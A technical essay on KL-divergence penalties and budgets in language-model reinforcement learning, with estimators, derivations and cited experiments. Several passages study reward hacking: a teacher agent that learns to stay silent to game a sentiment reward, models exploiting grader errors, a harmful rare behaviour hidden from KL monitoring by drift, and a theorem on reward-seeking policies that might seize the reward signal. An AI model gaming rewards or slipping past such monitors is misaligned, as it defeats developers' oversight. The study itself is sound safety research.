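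Best-of-n at ten nats also carries less risk than an arbitrary policy with the same KL. Its density n · uⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n, so it makes no event more than n times as likely as under the base policy. Best-of-60,000, which uses about ten nats, produces an event with a base probability of one in a billion at most 6 times in 100,000. The worst policy within a ten-nat budget produces it about half the time.

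Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning typically uses far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same reward, and concluded that KL shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimization between different algorithms. Some changes to a policy raise the KL without affecting any reward, and a small, well-targeted change can alter behavior substantially. Equating ten nats with best-of-60,000 therefore describes how far a policy could have been optimized, and a trained model with that KL may have gained much less.

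### A budget for every token

Developers may think of the budget as δ nats per token, which makes δm nats for a response of m tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, compare the best policy within this budget to best-of-n with n = exp(δm). They prove that the KL divergence between the two, divided by m, shrinks to zero as the responses grow longer. Their result extends earlier work on independent tokens, and it has these assumptions:

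- The base model is a Markov chain with finitely many states, such as all possible windows of the last few tokens. Its transition probabilities never change.
- The chain can get from any state to any other, doesn't cycle with a fixed period, and starts from its long-run distribution.
- The reward is *locally additive*, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each depend on two neighboring states.

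The proof uses the probability that the base model scores well by chance. For a long response of m tokens, the probability that the average reward per token reaches s falls roughly as exp(−m · I(s)), where I(s) is the smallest KL per token that a policy needs to average s. The best of exp(δm) samples therefore reaches about the level at which I(s) = δ, which is also the highest average that a policy can achieve within a KL budget of δ per token.

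Tosses of a fair coin show how quickly the two methods converge. With a KL budget of 0.368 nats per toss, the best policy lands heads 90% of the time. For eight tosses, the matching n is 19, and the best of 19 sequences averages 81% heads. For 80 tosses, n is about 6 trillion, and the best sequence averages 89% heads.

Real language models fit the assumptions loosely at best. A model with a long context window has an astronomical number of states, so the theorem may imply little about responses of realistic length. A model that ends its response can't return to earlier states, which breaks the second assumption. A single score for the finished response usually breaks the third. The theorem also allows the total difference to grow with length, as long as it grows more slowly than m.

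### From 1,000 tokens to 100,000

At 0.01 nats per token, going from 1,000 tokens to 100,000 raises the total KL from 10 nats to 1,000, and the number of samples in the theorem from 22,026 to about 10⁴³⁴. Nobody can run best-of-n with that many samples, but training can produce a policy with a divergence of 1,000 nats by slightly changing the distribution of each token.

The change is real optimization if the small departures all push toward higher reward. Suppose each token earns an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ. At 0.01 nats per token, the average reward per token can rise by at most 0.14σ at any length, and a reader who saw only one paragraph would notice almost nothing. But the standard deviation of the base policy's total reward grows only as the square root of the length, so a rise of 0.14σ per token puts the total 4.5 standard deviations above the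 base average for 1,000 tokens and 45 for 100,000.

If the total KL budget can be concentrated on a few tokens, a long task also permits much more extreme behavior at a single point. A thousand nats are enough to guarantee a passage of 72 tokens, each with a one-in-a-million probability under the base model. A cap of 0.01 nats at every token would prevent this.

In a few cases, the total KL needed for high reward doesn't grow with episode length. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies a base policy that is an ideal Bayesian imitator of people. The imitator gives some weight to every computable hypothesis about how people behave, including one in which they start maximizing the agent's reward after a certain unprecedented event. No earlier data can rule this out. If the hypothesis has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ when the event occurs, an agent can follow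 it with a total KL of 69 nats, whether it then acts for a thousand steps or a million.

A change in style can make the total KL grow as much as optimization does. Suppose the trained model always picks one of two synonyms that its base model used equally often, as with "yes" and "yeah" earlier. Each such choice adds 0.693 nats. If the choice comes up every 70 tokens, the KL averages about 0.01 nats per token and reaches about 1,000 nats over 100,000 tokens. The exact optimum would keep the synonyms in their base proportions unless the reward favored one of them, but training that adjusts billions of shared weights is rarely that precise.

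The ceiling helps distinguish these cases. With β = 0.1 and one final reward between 0 and 1, the reward gain can offset the penalty on at most 10 nats. If the measured total is 1,000 nats, the penalty on at least 990 of them is not offset. When rewards accrue throughout the task, we should expect good training to produce a total that grows with length, provided the reward grows too.

Another check is to compare the total KL of runs that reach the same reward. In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* reports that runs with a larger β reached the same training reward at a lower total KL. The runs with a smaller β therefore used more nats than that reward required. This comparison means little unless the reward is trustworthy, since a model can also use nats to exploit errors in its grader.

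A larger divergence can even accompany worse results. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics in two ways, by imitating a stronger model's solutions and by reinforcement learning. Imitation moved the model much further in KL and changed many words unrelated to the task. The model trained by imitation averaged 49.8% on mathematics, against 53.8% with reinforcement learning. On tasks that need little reasoning, imitation lowered the average score from 45.7% to 21.1%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 53.2%.

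The most direct test is to undo some of the changes and see whether performance drops. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, tested this in both directions with a 32-billion-parameter model on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. The researchers first had the base model write the responses, substituting the trained model's choice only where the two disagreed strongly. About 38 substitutions per response raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's level. Replacing about 29 of the trained model's tokens with the base model's choices lowered its accuracy to 8%, so the divergence at those tokens was clearly useful. If swapping back a set of tokens changed neither the accuracy nor anything else that users care about, we could call that part of the divergence stylistic.

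The KL from a change of style need not grow with response length. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025), one trained model included Python code in nearly all its responses to a sequence problem, compared with 35.1% for the base model, but didn't work through the code to get its answer. A second model, trained with a different reward, reached similar accuracy with much shorter responses. Always including code requires only ln(1/0.351), or 1.05 nats, if the model otherwise writes as its base would. The KL from useful changes can also be concentrated early in a response. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) finds that the per-step KL between trained and base models is largest in the opening tokens and then falls sharply, so multiplying an average from short responses by a longer length may greatly overestimate the total.

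Harmless drift can still hide a harmful change from anyone who monitors the total KL. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) simulates a base policy whose outputs follow a normal distribution and a new policy that, 5% of the time, does something six standard deviations away. If the rest of the new policy's behavior has drifted by 0.3 standard deviations, the new behavior raises the KL from 0.043 to 0.745 nats, which is hard to miss. With a drift of 2 standard deviations, it raises the KL from 2.000 to 2.624 nats, and a developer used to seeing 2 nats might mistake the increase for more drift.

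## How language-model training charges for divergence from the base model

The ceilings in the previous section hold for a policy that maximizes J, which subtracts β for every nat of total KL. Training programs can only estimate the gradient of J, the direction in which to change the model's weights, from a limited number of sampled responses. Programmers implement the KL part of this estimate in several ways, some of which apply a different β from the one the developer chose or penalize a different divergence.

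### In the reward or in the loss

Policy-gradient methods raise or lower the log-probability of each sampled token according to how well the response scored. One way to include the KL penalty is to subtract β times the response's log-ratio from the reward, treating the log-ratio as a constant, as Ziegler and colleagues did in 2019. Another is to add β times an estimate of the divergence to the loss instead, which the program differentiates and minimizes. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1, popularized this second method.

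The placements differ because the KL divergence depends on the policy through both the log-ratio of each response and how often each response occurs. Differentiating an estimate in the loss captures only the change in the log-ratios, since the program can't differentiate through the sampling, while an estimate in the reward captures only the change in how often responses occur. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that putting an unbiased estimate in both places gives the correct gradient when the policy being trained also generates the samples.

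### Three estimators

Most programs use one of three estimators from a blog post by John Schulman. If ℓ = ln(π/π₀) is the log-ratio of a sampled token, they are

k1 = ℓ, k2 = ℓ²/2, k3 = exp(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ.

For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, with a fair base, k1 and k3 both average 0.368, the true divergence, while k2 averages 0.285. k3 adds the term exp(−ℓ) − 1 to k1. This term averages zero, so it doesn't change the mean, but it can cancel much of the noise, which is why many developers prefer k3. For a coin that lands heads 57% of the time, it cuts the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.002. It doesn't help for the 90% coin, where the standard deviation is 0.66 for k1 and 0.67 for k3.

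An estimator with the correct value can still have the wrong gradient. Suppose the coin's only parameter is the log-odds of heads. We can then compute the average gradient of each version of the penalty. A positive average means training moves the coin back toward fair.

| Penalty | 57% coin | 90% coin |
|---|---|---|
| True KL divergence | 0.069 | 0.198 |
| k1 in the reward | 0.069 | 0.198 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
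| k2 in the loss | 0.069 | 0.198 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.070 | 0.400 |
| k3 in the reward | −0.001 | −0.202 |

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* points out that k1 adds noise but no penalty when it is used in the loss. There, k2 gives the wrong value for the divergence but the right gradient, and k3 gives the gradient of the opposite divergence, D(π₀‖π). When k3 is used in the reward, its gradient is the correct gradient minus the gradient of the opposite divergence, so for this coin the penalty pushes the policy away from its base.

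In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) correct the gradient of k3 for single tokens by multiplying k3 by the ratio of π to a frozen copy of π. This ratio always equals 1, but its derivative supplies the missing part of the gradient. For the 90% coin, the two parts are 0.400 and −0.202, which add up to the correct 0.198.

Penalizing the opposite divergence matters most for rare behavior. Suppose the base policy picks a token once in a million times, and only that token earns a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. At β = 0.1, the token's optimal probability is 2.2% under the true KL penalty but about 1 − β, or 90%, with k3 in the loss. The opposite divergence averages over the base policy's choices, so it mainly penalizes making common tokens rare and hardly depends on how rare the newly favored token was. The 90% optimum has a KL divergence of 12.1 nats from the base policy, above the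 10-nat ceiling for a true penalty with β = 0.1. Training still has to sample the rare token before it can reinforce it.

The experimental results mostly match the algebra. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* found that k3 in the loss and a correct gradient gave similar trade-offs between reward and KL when an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model stayed close to its base. In a second test, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so the two models started much further apart. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while k3 reduced it only a little.

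Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with β between 0.05 and 1. With k3 in the reward, runs collapsed partly or completely at every β. With k1 in the loss, some runs became unstable, and the stable ones performed much like runs without a penalty. Runs with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss were stable, but k1 in the reward produced better models. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its average relative advantage was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions.

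Equal values of β may not give equally strong penalties in this comparison. The gradient of k3 can be larger than the true gradient, as it is for the 90% coin, and in these experiments performance fell as β rose. Some of the advantage of k1 may therefore come from a weaker effective penalty. Shah and colleagues measured entropy and the divergence in the opposite direction but could not use them to explain the difference.

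### What a token-local loss leaves out

A *token-local* loss sums the per-step KLs along a sampled response and differentiates each one with respect to the choice at that step. Even when every KL is exact, the gradient can be wrong for the whole response because it omits the effect of earlier tokens on later histories, and therefore on later divergences.

We can calculate the effect in the two-letter example, where BB has a reward of ln 5 and β = 1. Let p be the probability that the first letter is B, and q the probability of a second B after it. After an A there is no reward to gain, so the policy stays even. Write d(x) for the KL divergence of a coin with probability x of heads from a fair coin. Then

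J = p·q·ln 5 − d(p) − p·d(q).

The derivative of d(x) is ln(x/(1 − x)). Setting the derivatives of J to zero gives

ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln 5 and ln(p/(1 − p)) = q·ln 5 − d(q).

The first equation gives q = 5/6. The right side of the second equation is then 1.341 − 0.243 = ln 3, so p = 3/4, as before.

A token-local program samples the first letter, computes d(q) if that letter is B, and differentiates with respect to q alone. The factor p in p·d(q) comes from the sampling, so the program misses its derivative, and −d(q) disappears from the second equation. The condition for the first letter becomes

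ln(p/(1 − p)) = q·ln 5 = 1.341,

which gives p = 0.793. The second letter's equation doesn't change. Training therefore comes to rest at a total KL of

d(0.793) + 0.793 × 0.243 = 0.183 + 0.192 = 0.375 nats,

instead of 0.313. The resulting policy writes BA with probability 0.132 and AA with probability 0.104, though both have zero reward, so it isn't the tilted distribution for any β.

J falls only slightly here, from 0.693 to 0.688, because little divergence remains after the first letter. In general, for given later behavior, a token-local loss multiplies the odds between two tokens by e raised to the difference in later KL. In the example, this factor is 1.27, which turns odds of 3 into 3.82. If one opening leads to 10 more nats of later divergence than another, the factor is 22,026.

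To get the full gradient, a program multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. The products with earlier log-ratios average to zero, so the program can leave those log-ratios out. The sum gets noisier as responses get longer. In the imitation experiment with the 70-billion-parameter model, whole-sequence gradients still reduced the divergence faster than the best token-local version, and variance reduction sped this up further.

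Zhang and Ba recommend token-local penalties for reasoning models, which write long responses and are trained with reliable rewards. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. GRPO averaged 31.2% over seven datasets, or 34.8% with a slowly moving reference model. WARP, an earlier method with a whole-sequence penalty and a moving reference, averaged 10.6%. WARP is a different algorithm, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

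Shah and colleagues' results favor the whole-sequence penalty, but their mathematics responses had at most 1,024 tokens. Both findings could hold if, in long responses, noise outweighs the missing term. Raising a benchmark score is also a different goal from optimizing J. A developer who relies on β to limit total KL has reason to prefer the full gradient even if it trains more slowly.

### Sums, averages and constants

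The scale of the KL term determines the penalty per nat of divergence from the base model. If training sums the per-step KLs and multiplies by β, the penalty is β per nat at any response length. If it averages them over the L tokens of a response without rescaling the reward, the penalty is β/L per nat. Dividing the sum by a fixed constant C gives a penalty of β/C per nat, which is the same objective as the sum with a smaller coefficient.

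The table uses β = 0.1 and C = 1,000, and assumes that all responses have the same length. The ceilings apply to a single reward between 0 and 1.

| Treatment | Price per nat, 100 tokens | Price per nat, 10,000 tokens | Ceiling on total KL, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL summed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 nats |
| KL averaged over tokens | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100,000 nats |
| KL sum divided by 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 10,000 nats |
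| Reward and KL terms both averaged | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 nats |

*Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) describes an objective of the second kind. The objective trains a small model to answer in the user's language from English documents. It averages the model's KL from a stronger teacher over the response's tokens but does not average the reward. As written, such an objective favors padding. A response with 5 nats of divergence in 100 tokens averages 0.05 per token, but adding 900 tokens on which the model matches the teacher lowers the average to 0.005. The training program differentiates the KL term directly and treats the sampled length as fixed, so its gradient does not encourage padding.

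The length factor cancels when it also multiplies the reward term. Many programs average the whole loss over a response's tokens, which changes each response's weight in the loss but not the weight of KL relative to reward within that response. Shah and colleagues divide the whole objective by the number of tokens in the batch, so all its responses share one factor.

GRPO also rescales the reward. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation σ. If the KL term is in the loss, it isn't divided by σ, so the penalty per nat is βσ in the original reward units. With rewards of 0 or 1, σ is about 0.5 on a prompt that the model solves half the time and about 0.1 on one that it solves 1% of the time, so the penalty is five times weaker, relative to reward, on the harder prompt. If the KL penalty is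 inside the reward, both are divided by σ and the penalty per nat remains β.

### Different coefficients for different tokens

Some developers vary the coefficient within a response. Shah and colleagues cite a proposal by Vassoyan and others to remove the penalty at critical tokens so that the model explores more. The objective then depends on more than total KL, as it does when β changes during an episode.

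In the two-letter example, removing the penalty on the first letter makes the agent always start with B and then write a second B five times in six. Removing it on the second letter instead makes the agent start with B five times in six and always follow it with another B. Both policies write BB with probability 0.833, but the first diverges by 0.936 nats and the second by 0.820. A tilted policy would reach the same probability with only 0.753 nats. The divergence from one unpenalized token also has no useful upper limit, because the model could always pick a token with a base probability of one in a million, which would add 13.8 nats without penalty.

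A KL coefficient of zero is harmless on text the model did not write, because that text adds nothing to the total KL. In Zhang and Ba's search experiments, the training loss includes the model's reasoning and queries but excludes the retrieved documents.

### Resetting the reference

A developer can also replace the reference model during training with a recent copy of the policy. Shah and colleagues cite Bartoldson and others, who report that regular resets can close the performance gap between runs with and without a KL penalty. Each reset returns the penalty to zero, however far the model has diverged from the original reference, and the penalty then measures divergence from the new one.

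If training reaches the optimum before each reset, n rounds with coefficient β give the same policy as one round with β/n. Take the one-in-a-million event with a reward of 1 and β = 0.2:

| Round | Probability of the event | KL from the current reference (nats) | KL from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 2.2% | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 77% | 2.4 | 10.0 |
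| 4 | 99.8% | 0.25 | 13.8 |

Each round ends at most 2.4 nats from that round's reference model, well within the 5-nat ceiling for β = 0.2, but the final model is 13.8 nats from the original. To limit total KL across resets, a developer has to keep the original model and measure from it.

Every ten training steps, Zhang and Ba's method sets the weights of its moving reference to 99% of their old values plus 1% of the current policy's, so an old policy's influence fades over roughly 1,000 steps. The penalty therefore mainly limits how fast the policy changes. With this method, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on the OlympiadBench mathematics problems rose from 50.8% to 53.9%. This gain may be worthwhile, but it comes from relaxing the limit on divergence from the original model.

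### Algorithms built on the recursion

Most of these programs follow an estimated gradient and never compute a soft value. Several other algorithms use the recursion directly.

KL-regularized Q-learning (KLQ), by Brown and colleagues, starts from the policy formula rearranged as

Q(h,a) = β ln(π(a|h)/π₀(a|h)) + V(h).

The language model provides π, and a small extra output on the same network provides V. For each sampled token, the program computes the error

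δ = r + V(h′) − Q(h,a),

which compares the predicted value of the token with what followed. It adds up the later errors, giving less weight to more distant ones, and uses least squares to move Q toward the corrected value. Training Q also changes the policy, since the policy is part of Q's definition.

Every error is zero at the solution of the two-letter example. For a first B, V(h′) = ln 3 and Q = ln 1.5 + ln 2 = ln 3. For a second B, r = ln 5 and Q = ln(5/3) + ln 3 = ln 5. The future KL needs no separate term because V already includes it.

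Brown and colleagues prove that KLQ's exact updates match those of a modified version of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient algorithm. They tested both algorithms with 1-billion-parameter models on summarization and dialogue. The two reached similar rewards at similar divergences, but GPT-4o mini, as judge, preferred KLQ's responses at every KL coefficient tested. Each comparison used only 32 prompts, so this result is only suggestive.

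In Q♯, the method by Zhou and colleagues described earlier, a small predictor of final rewards supplies soft values that reweight the tokens of a fixed base model. For each training example, the current guided policy generates the start of a response, and the base model completes it from a random point. The predictor therefore learns from prefixes that the guided policy reaches, while the rewards still come from base-model continuations, as the soft-value formula requires.

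A 1-billion-parameter predictor raised the accuracy of a larger base model, Llama 3.1 70B, on competition mathematics from 60.6% to 63.1%, at a divergence of about 5. A 3-billion-parameter predictor raised it to 64.1% at the same divergence. Zhou and colleagues also tested path-finding in a star-shaped graph, where ordinary pretraining taught the model to guess the first step. Q♯ solved the task almost perfectly, while REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, did no better than guessing, and DPO's accuracy fell to zero. An earlier method that reweights by average reward did about as well as Q♯, so the advantage here comes from guiding the model with a learned value, not from the soft value in particular.

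Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, which Zhang revised in October 2026, addresses training with stale data. When agents take minutes to finish a task, the model that generated a trajectory, called the sampler, is often several updates behind the model in training. The usual correction multiplies each update by a ratio of the two models' probabilities, which can become extreme on long trajectories, so programs commonly clip it and bias the update. Zhang's method, KLPO, takes the sampler μ as the base of the tilted distribution and fits the logarithm of its formula by least squares. For a whole response y, the error to reduce is

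β ln(π(y)/μ(y)) − R(y) + c,

where c = β ln E_μ[exp(R/β)] is the soft value of the prompt. The probability ratio appears only inside a logarithm, so there is nothing to clip. Weighting each squared error by 1/L leaves the exact solution unchanged, although at equal error a 100-token response then counts ten times as much as a 1,000-token one.

Estimating c takes several responses to the same prompt or some other source of information. KLPO's token-level version instead needs only the final reward of one response per prompt and local KL corrections at each token, with no separate value model. It remains valid when tools return random results, while the whole-response version can again attribute lucky results to good choices.

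The token-level version has a different optimum because it scores each token by how well the sampler would continue from it, ignoring the policy's improvements at later tokens. In the two-letter example with the base policy as sampler, a first B is worth ½ · ln 5, so the policy picks it with probability 0.691 and writes BB 57.6% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the full recursion. Zhang proves these properties and leaves large-scale experiments to future work. KLPO measures divergence from the sampler, so updating the sampler resets the reference point, and the total KL from the original model isn't limited.

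### Which developers keep the penalty

Some developers keep a KL penalty and others drop it. DeepSeek-R1's developers followed GRPO and put k3 in the loss. Zhang and Ba cite 2025 papers by Liu and others and by the Kimi team as evidence that large training runs still use a KL term. The developers of DAPO, a 2025 method, dropped the term to let the model explore further and to save the memory a reference model takes up. Lambert lists Kimi K3 among the models without a KL penalty, so the Kimi team's work is cited as an example of both practices. According to Shah and colleagues, the maintainers of Prime-RL, a widely used training library, seem to have removed the option of a KL term in the loss.

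In experiments, whether a KL penalty helps also depends on the setting. When Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the inputs and outputs of code, using fresh samples, the run without a KL penalty did best. When the samples came from a version of the model 5 to 20 updates old, runs without a penalty became unstable, and a penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 stabilized them, using either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. Zhang and Ba needed a small positive β to prevent collapse when they updated all of a model's weights.

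A penalty can also protect behavior that the reward measures poorly. In *Distill Where the Student Goes*, training on reward alone sometimes lowered the share of answers in the correct language by up to 27 percentage points, even though the reward included a language check. Adding a KL penalty toward the teacher prevented these drops. The case for a penalty is therefore stronger when samples are stale or the reward is partial. Developers should say which model their KL term refers to, since a penalty toward a recent copy or a teacher doesn't limit divergence from the original model.

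### What still limits a run without a penalty

Without a KL term toward the original model, the objective doesn't penalize total KL. Many developers still clip their updates. PPO's clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction, typically 20%, from its value in the previous round. This restrains the change in each round but doesn't limit the total over many rounds. At 20% per round, a token's probability can rise from one in a million to nearly 1 in 76 rounds. Even within a round, the probability can move past the clipping threshold, because updates for other tokens change the same weights. If the program makes only one update per batch of fresh samples, clipping has no effect, because the ratio of the token's current probability to its previous one is exactly 1 when the program computes the gradient.

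With GRPO's baseline, the reward contributes no gradient on a prompt when every sampled response earns the same reward. Once a model always succeeds on a prompt, the reward therefore stops reinforcing its behavior there, though updates for other prompts can still change that behavior.

Early stopping limits the number of updates, but the divergence they produce depends on the learning rate, the rewards and chance. A developer can turn early stopping into a KL budget by measuring total KL from the original model during training and stopping when it reaches a chosen value. The previous section's limits on rare events then apply on average over the measured prompts, because they hold for any policy with that KL, however it was trained.

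## Where the budget is spent in practice and what it fails to prevent

A developer who stops training at a total of 10 nats knows how far the model has moved, but not which changes in its behavior account for them. Cohen and colleagues trained a language model under a hard KL budget and recorded where in each conversation it departed from its base policy.

### A teacher that stops talking

The agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model without chat training, was the teacher's base policy and also wrote the student's lines. A sentiment classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it was, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Rewards were not discounted, and an episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. The reward is a plausible proxy for good teaching, since good teachers often have cheerful students,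 but few people would want a teacher to maximize it.

The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token. A low penalty made no difference once the agent had found a high-reward strategy, and with a penalty high enough to matter at that point, the agent never learned anything. They then built a KL budget into the policy. At each token, the network outputs the fraction of the remaining budget to use, initially 1/16. The program mixes the network's preferred distribution with the base distribution until the per-step KL equals that amount, if possible. It then samples a token and subtracts the token's log-ratio from the budget. The average log-ratio is the per-step KL, so this step's KL plus the average remaining budget equals the current budget, which is the condition for dividing the budget consistently across branches. The total budget rose from zero to its final value of 10 or 20 nats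 over the first half of training.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The classifier gives an empty student reply a neutral score of 0.5, and a silent teacher could get that score repeatedly. The agent used much of its budget in the first few turns to establish the silence. Mixtral then gave the pattern a high probability of continuing, so each further empty turn added little KL. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which likewise used KL only once and fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the episode. With 10 nats, the agent didn't have enough budget to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but it used nearly all of it moving toward silence and partly succeeded.

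GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of pairs in which it chose the agent with the larger budget, with margins of error of about 2 to 5 points:

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

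Longer conversations did not dilute the change, even though the same budget then allows less KL per token. When Cohen and colleagues retrained the agents on 512-token episodes, the 10-nat agents left about the same share of their turns empty as before, and the 20-nat agents left a larger share empty. Twenty nats over 512 tokens is the same average as 10 nats over 256, about 0.04 nats per token, but the agents with the larger total were silent more consistently. They therefore advise developers to think in terms of total KL.

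The experiment used three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10. The results exclude one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others. They therefore show what a well-optimized agent can do within a budget, but are less informative about how often training produces such an agent.

If one in 22,000 of the base model's conversations is of a certain kind, a policy that copies only those conversations uses about 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who is apologizing for being a bother, so they infer that the 10-nat agent is more than 10 nats from the people whose writing Mixtral imitates. This is a guess, since nobody has counted such conversations. The set-up may also have made it easy for the teacher to stay silent, because the student almost always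 produced its most probable next token.

### Why an ideal imitator leaves room for reward-seeking

An agent can be close to an imitator but far from the people the imitator copies. If people never take some action and the imitator takes it 1% of the time, an agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has a KL of zero from the imitator. The people's KL from the imitator, which imitation training reduces, is only 0.01 nats, but the agent's KL from the people is infinite.

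Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about how far an agent can exploit this gap. Their imitator is the ideal Bayesian one described earlier, which uses Solomonoff induction. It represents each computable hypothesis about how people act as a program and gives a program of L bits a prior weight of 2⁻ᴸ. It then updates the weights by Bayes' theorem and predicts with the weighted average.

Let E be an event that has never happened. For any program in the mixture, we can write an altered program that behaves identically until E happens, then searches for a policy with high expected reward and follows it. If the alteration takes at most Δ extra bits, the altered program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's prior weight. The two have made the same predictions so far, so the data has not changed this ratio. So when E happens, the altered programs together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.

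The imitator therefore gives every later sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy does. The log-ratio is at most Δ·ln 2 for every sequence, so the KL is at most Δ·ln 2 nats, however long the agent continues. Because this limit holds for each sequence and not only on average, a density-ratio cap of 2^Δ would also permit the reward-seeking policy. The agent can also imitate the base policy until E happens, which uses no KL and leaves the whole budget for afterward.

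The extra bits describe the reward function, the event E, the search procedure and one number, which is the target reward multiplied by the probability of the history so far. The agent can keep this number short by aiming slightly below the best reward. Even if the history had a probability of 2 to the power of minus one billion, about 40 bits would specify the number's order of magnitude and 7 more would bring the target within 1% of the optimum.

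More training data helps only because simple events occur in it and are then no longer unprecedented. After a million steps, E could be the arrival of step one billion, which is just as easy to describe. The complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem doesn't show that the budgets in the experiment would fail in this way. Twenty nats is about 29 bits, and a program that recognizes an event and searches for a good policy would normally be much longer than that. Budgets of hundreds or thousands of nats are more vulnerable to this failure, and an agent can use up that much on a long task even with a tiny KL per token.

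The argument for danger also assumes that near-maximal reward is harmful, for instance because the agent can secure it only by taking control of the reward signal, and that the agent can find such a strategy. It further requires the base policy to resemble Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run exactly. Cohen and colleagues treat Solomonoff induction as a model of very careful, open-minded prediction, and cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalize well because they approximate its bias toward short programs. Their experiment supports part of this account, because training amplified silence, a simple behavior that people rarely show. It doesn't test whether high-reward policies are simple in general, because silence would be easy to describe whatever the reward was.

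### A base policy that asks for help

The proposed remedy is to measure KL from a *pessimistic* imitator, which keeps a set of leading hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. If one hypothesis gives action A 70% and action B 30%, and another gives A 40% and B 60%, the imitator gives A 40% and B 30%. It asks a person for help the remaining 30% of the time.

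If the set contains the correct description of the people, the pessimistic probability of an action never exceeds the true one. Any policy's KL from the pessimistic imitator is then at least its KL from the people, so a budget of 10 nats from the imitator keeps the agent within 10 nats of the people and rules out any action they would never take.

The guarantee places a heavy burden on whoever answers the agent's requests for help. To keep the correct hypothesis in the set with high probability, the designer must admit hypotheses whose weight is small compared with the correct one's prior weight. A program that describes a person's behavior is presumably very long, so that prior weight is tiny and the set is large. The more hypotheses the set contains, the lower the minimum probabilities and the more often the agent asks for help. Requests do become rarer over time, since the sum of the cubes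 of their probabilities is finite.

Staying close to human behavior may also limit how far the agent can surpass people. But the main obstacle is that nobody knows how to approximate the pessimistic imitator efficiently. An ensemble of models might help, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse one where errors could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses.

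### Which tokens change

The silent teacher used its budget early because the pattern, once established, sustained itself. In training on mathematics, by contrast, the model changed noticeably at only a minority of token positions. *Sparse but Critical*, the March 2026 study whose token swaps were described earlier, compared the next-token distributions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with those of two versions trained by reinforcement learning, at each position of the trained versions' responses. The distributions were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions for the version trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and at more than 98% for the version trained with SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe.

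The study measured Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and never exceeds ln 2. It is good for locating changes but poor for measuring how many nats they use. If training makes a token certain, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.67 when the base probability was 1% and 0.69 when it was one in a million, but the KL is 4.6 nats in the first case and 13.8 in the second. A position that looks only slightly more changed than another could therefore use three times as much of a KL budget.

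Most changes favored tokens that were already likely under the base model. Where the distributions differed substantially, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Divergence was highest near the start of a response and rose slightly near the end, where the model formats its answer and stops, but individual responses also had large changes in between.

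The swapping experiments show that these scattered changes affect accuracy. On AIME 2024, the base model's accuracy rose from 8% to over 44% when the DAPO version chose about 280 tokens per response, or 7.8% of the total. Replacing about 173 of the DAPO version's tokens with the base model's choices cut its accuracy from 44.8% to below 8.5%. On AIME 2025, 13 tokens from the SimpleRL version raised the base model's accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%, above the SimpleRL version's 12.7%. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, so the improvement didn't depend on a single early switch like the teacher's.

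*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang et al., August 2026) describes a case where training seems to change the wrong tokens. There is no answer key, so the model answers each question several times, and training rewards the responses that agree with the most common answer. Accuracy improves at first, then falls sharply, and the model eventually gives the same final answer to whole batches of different questions.

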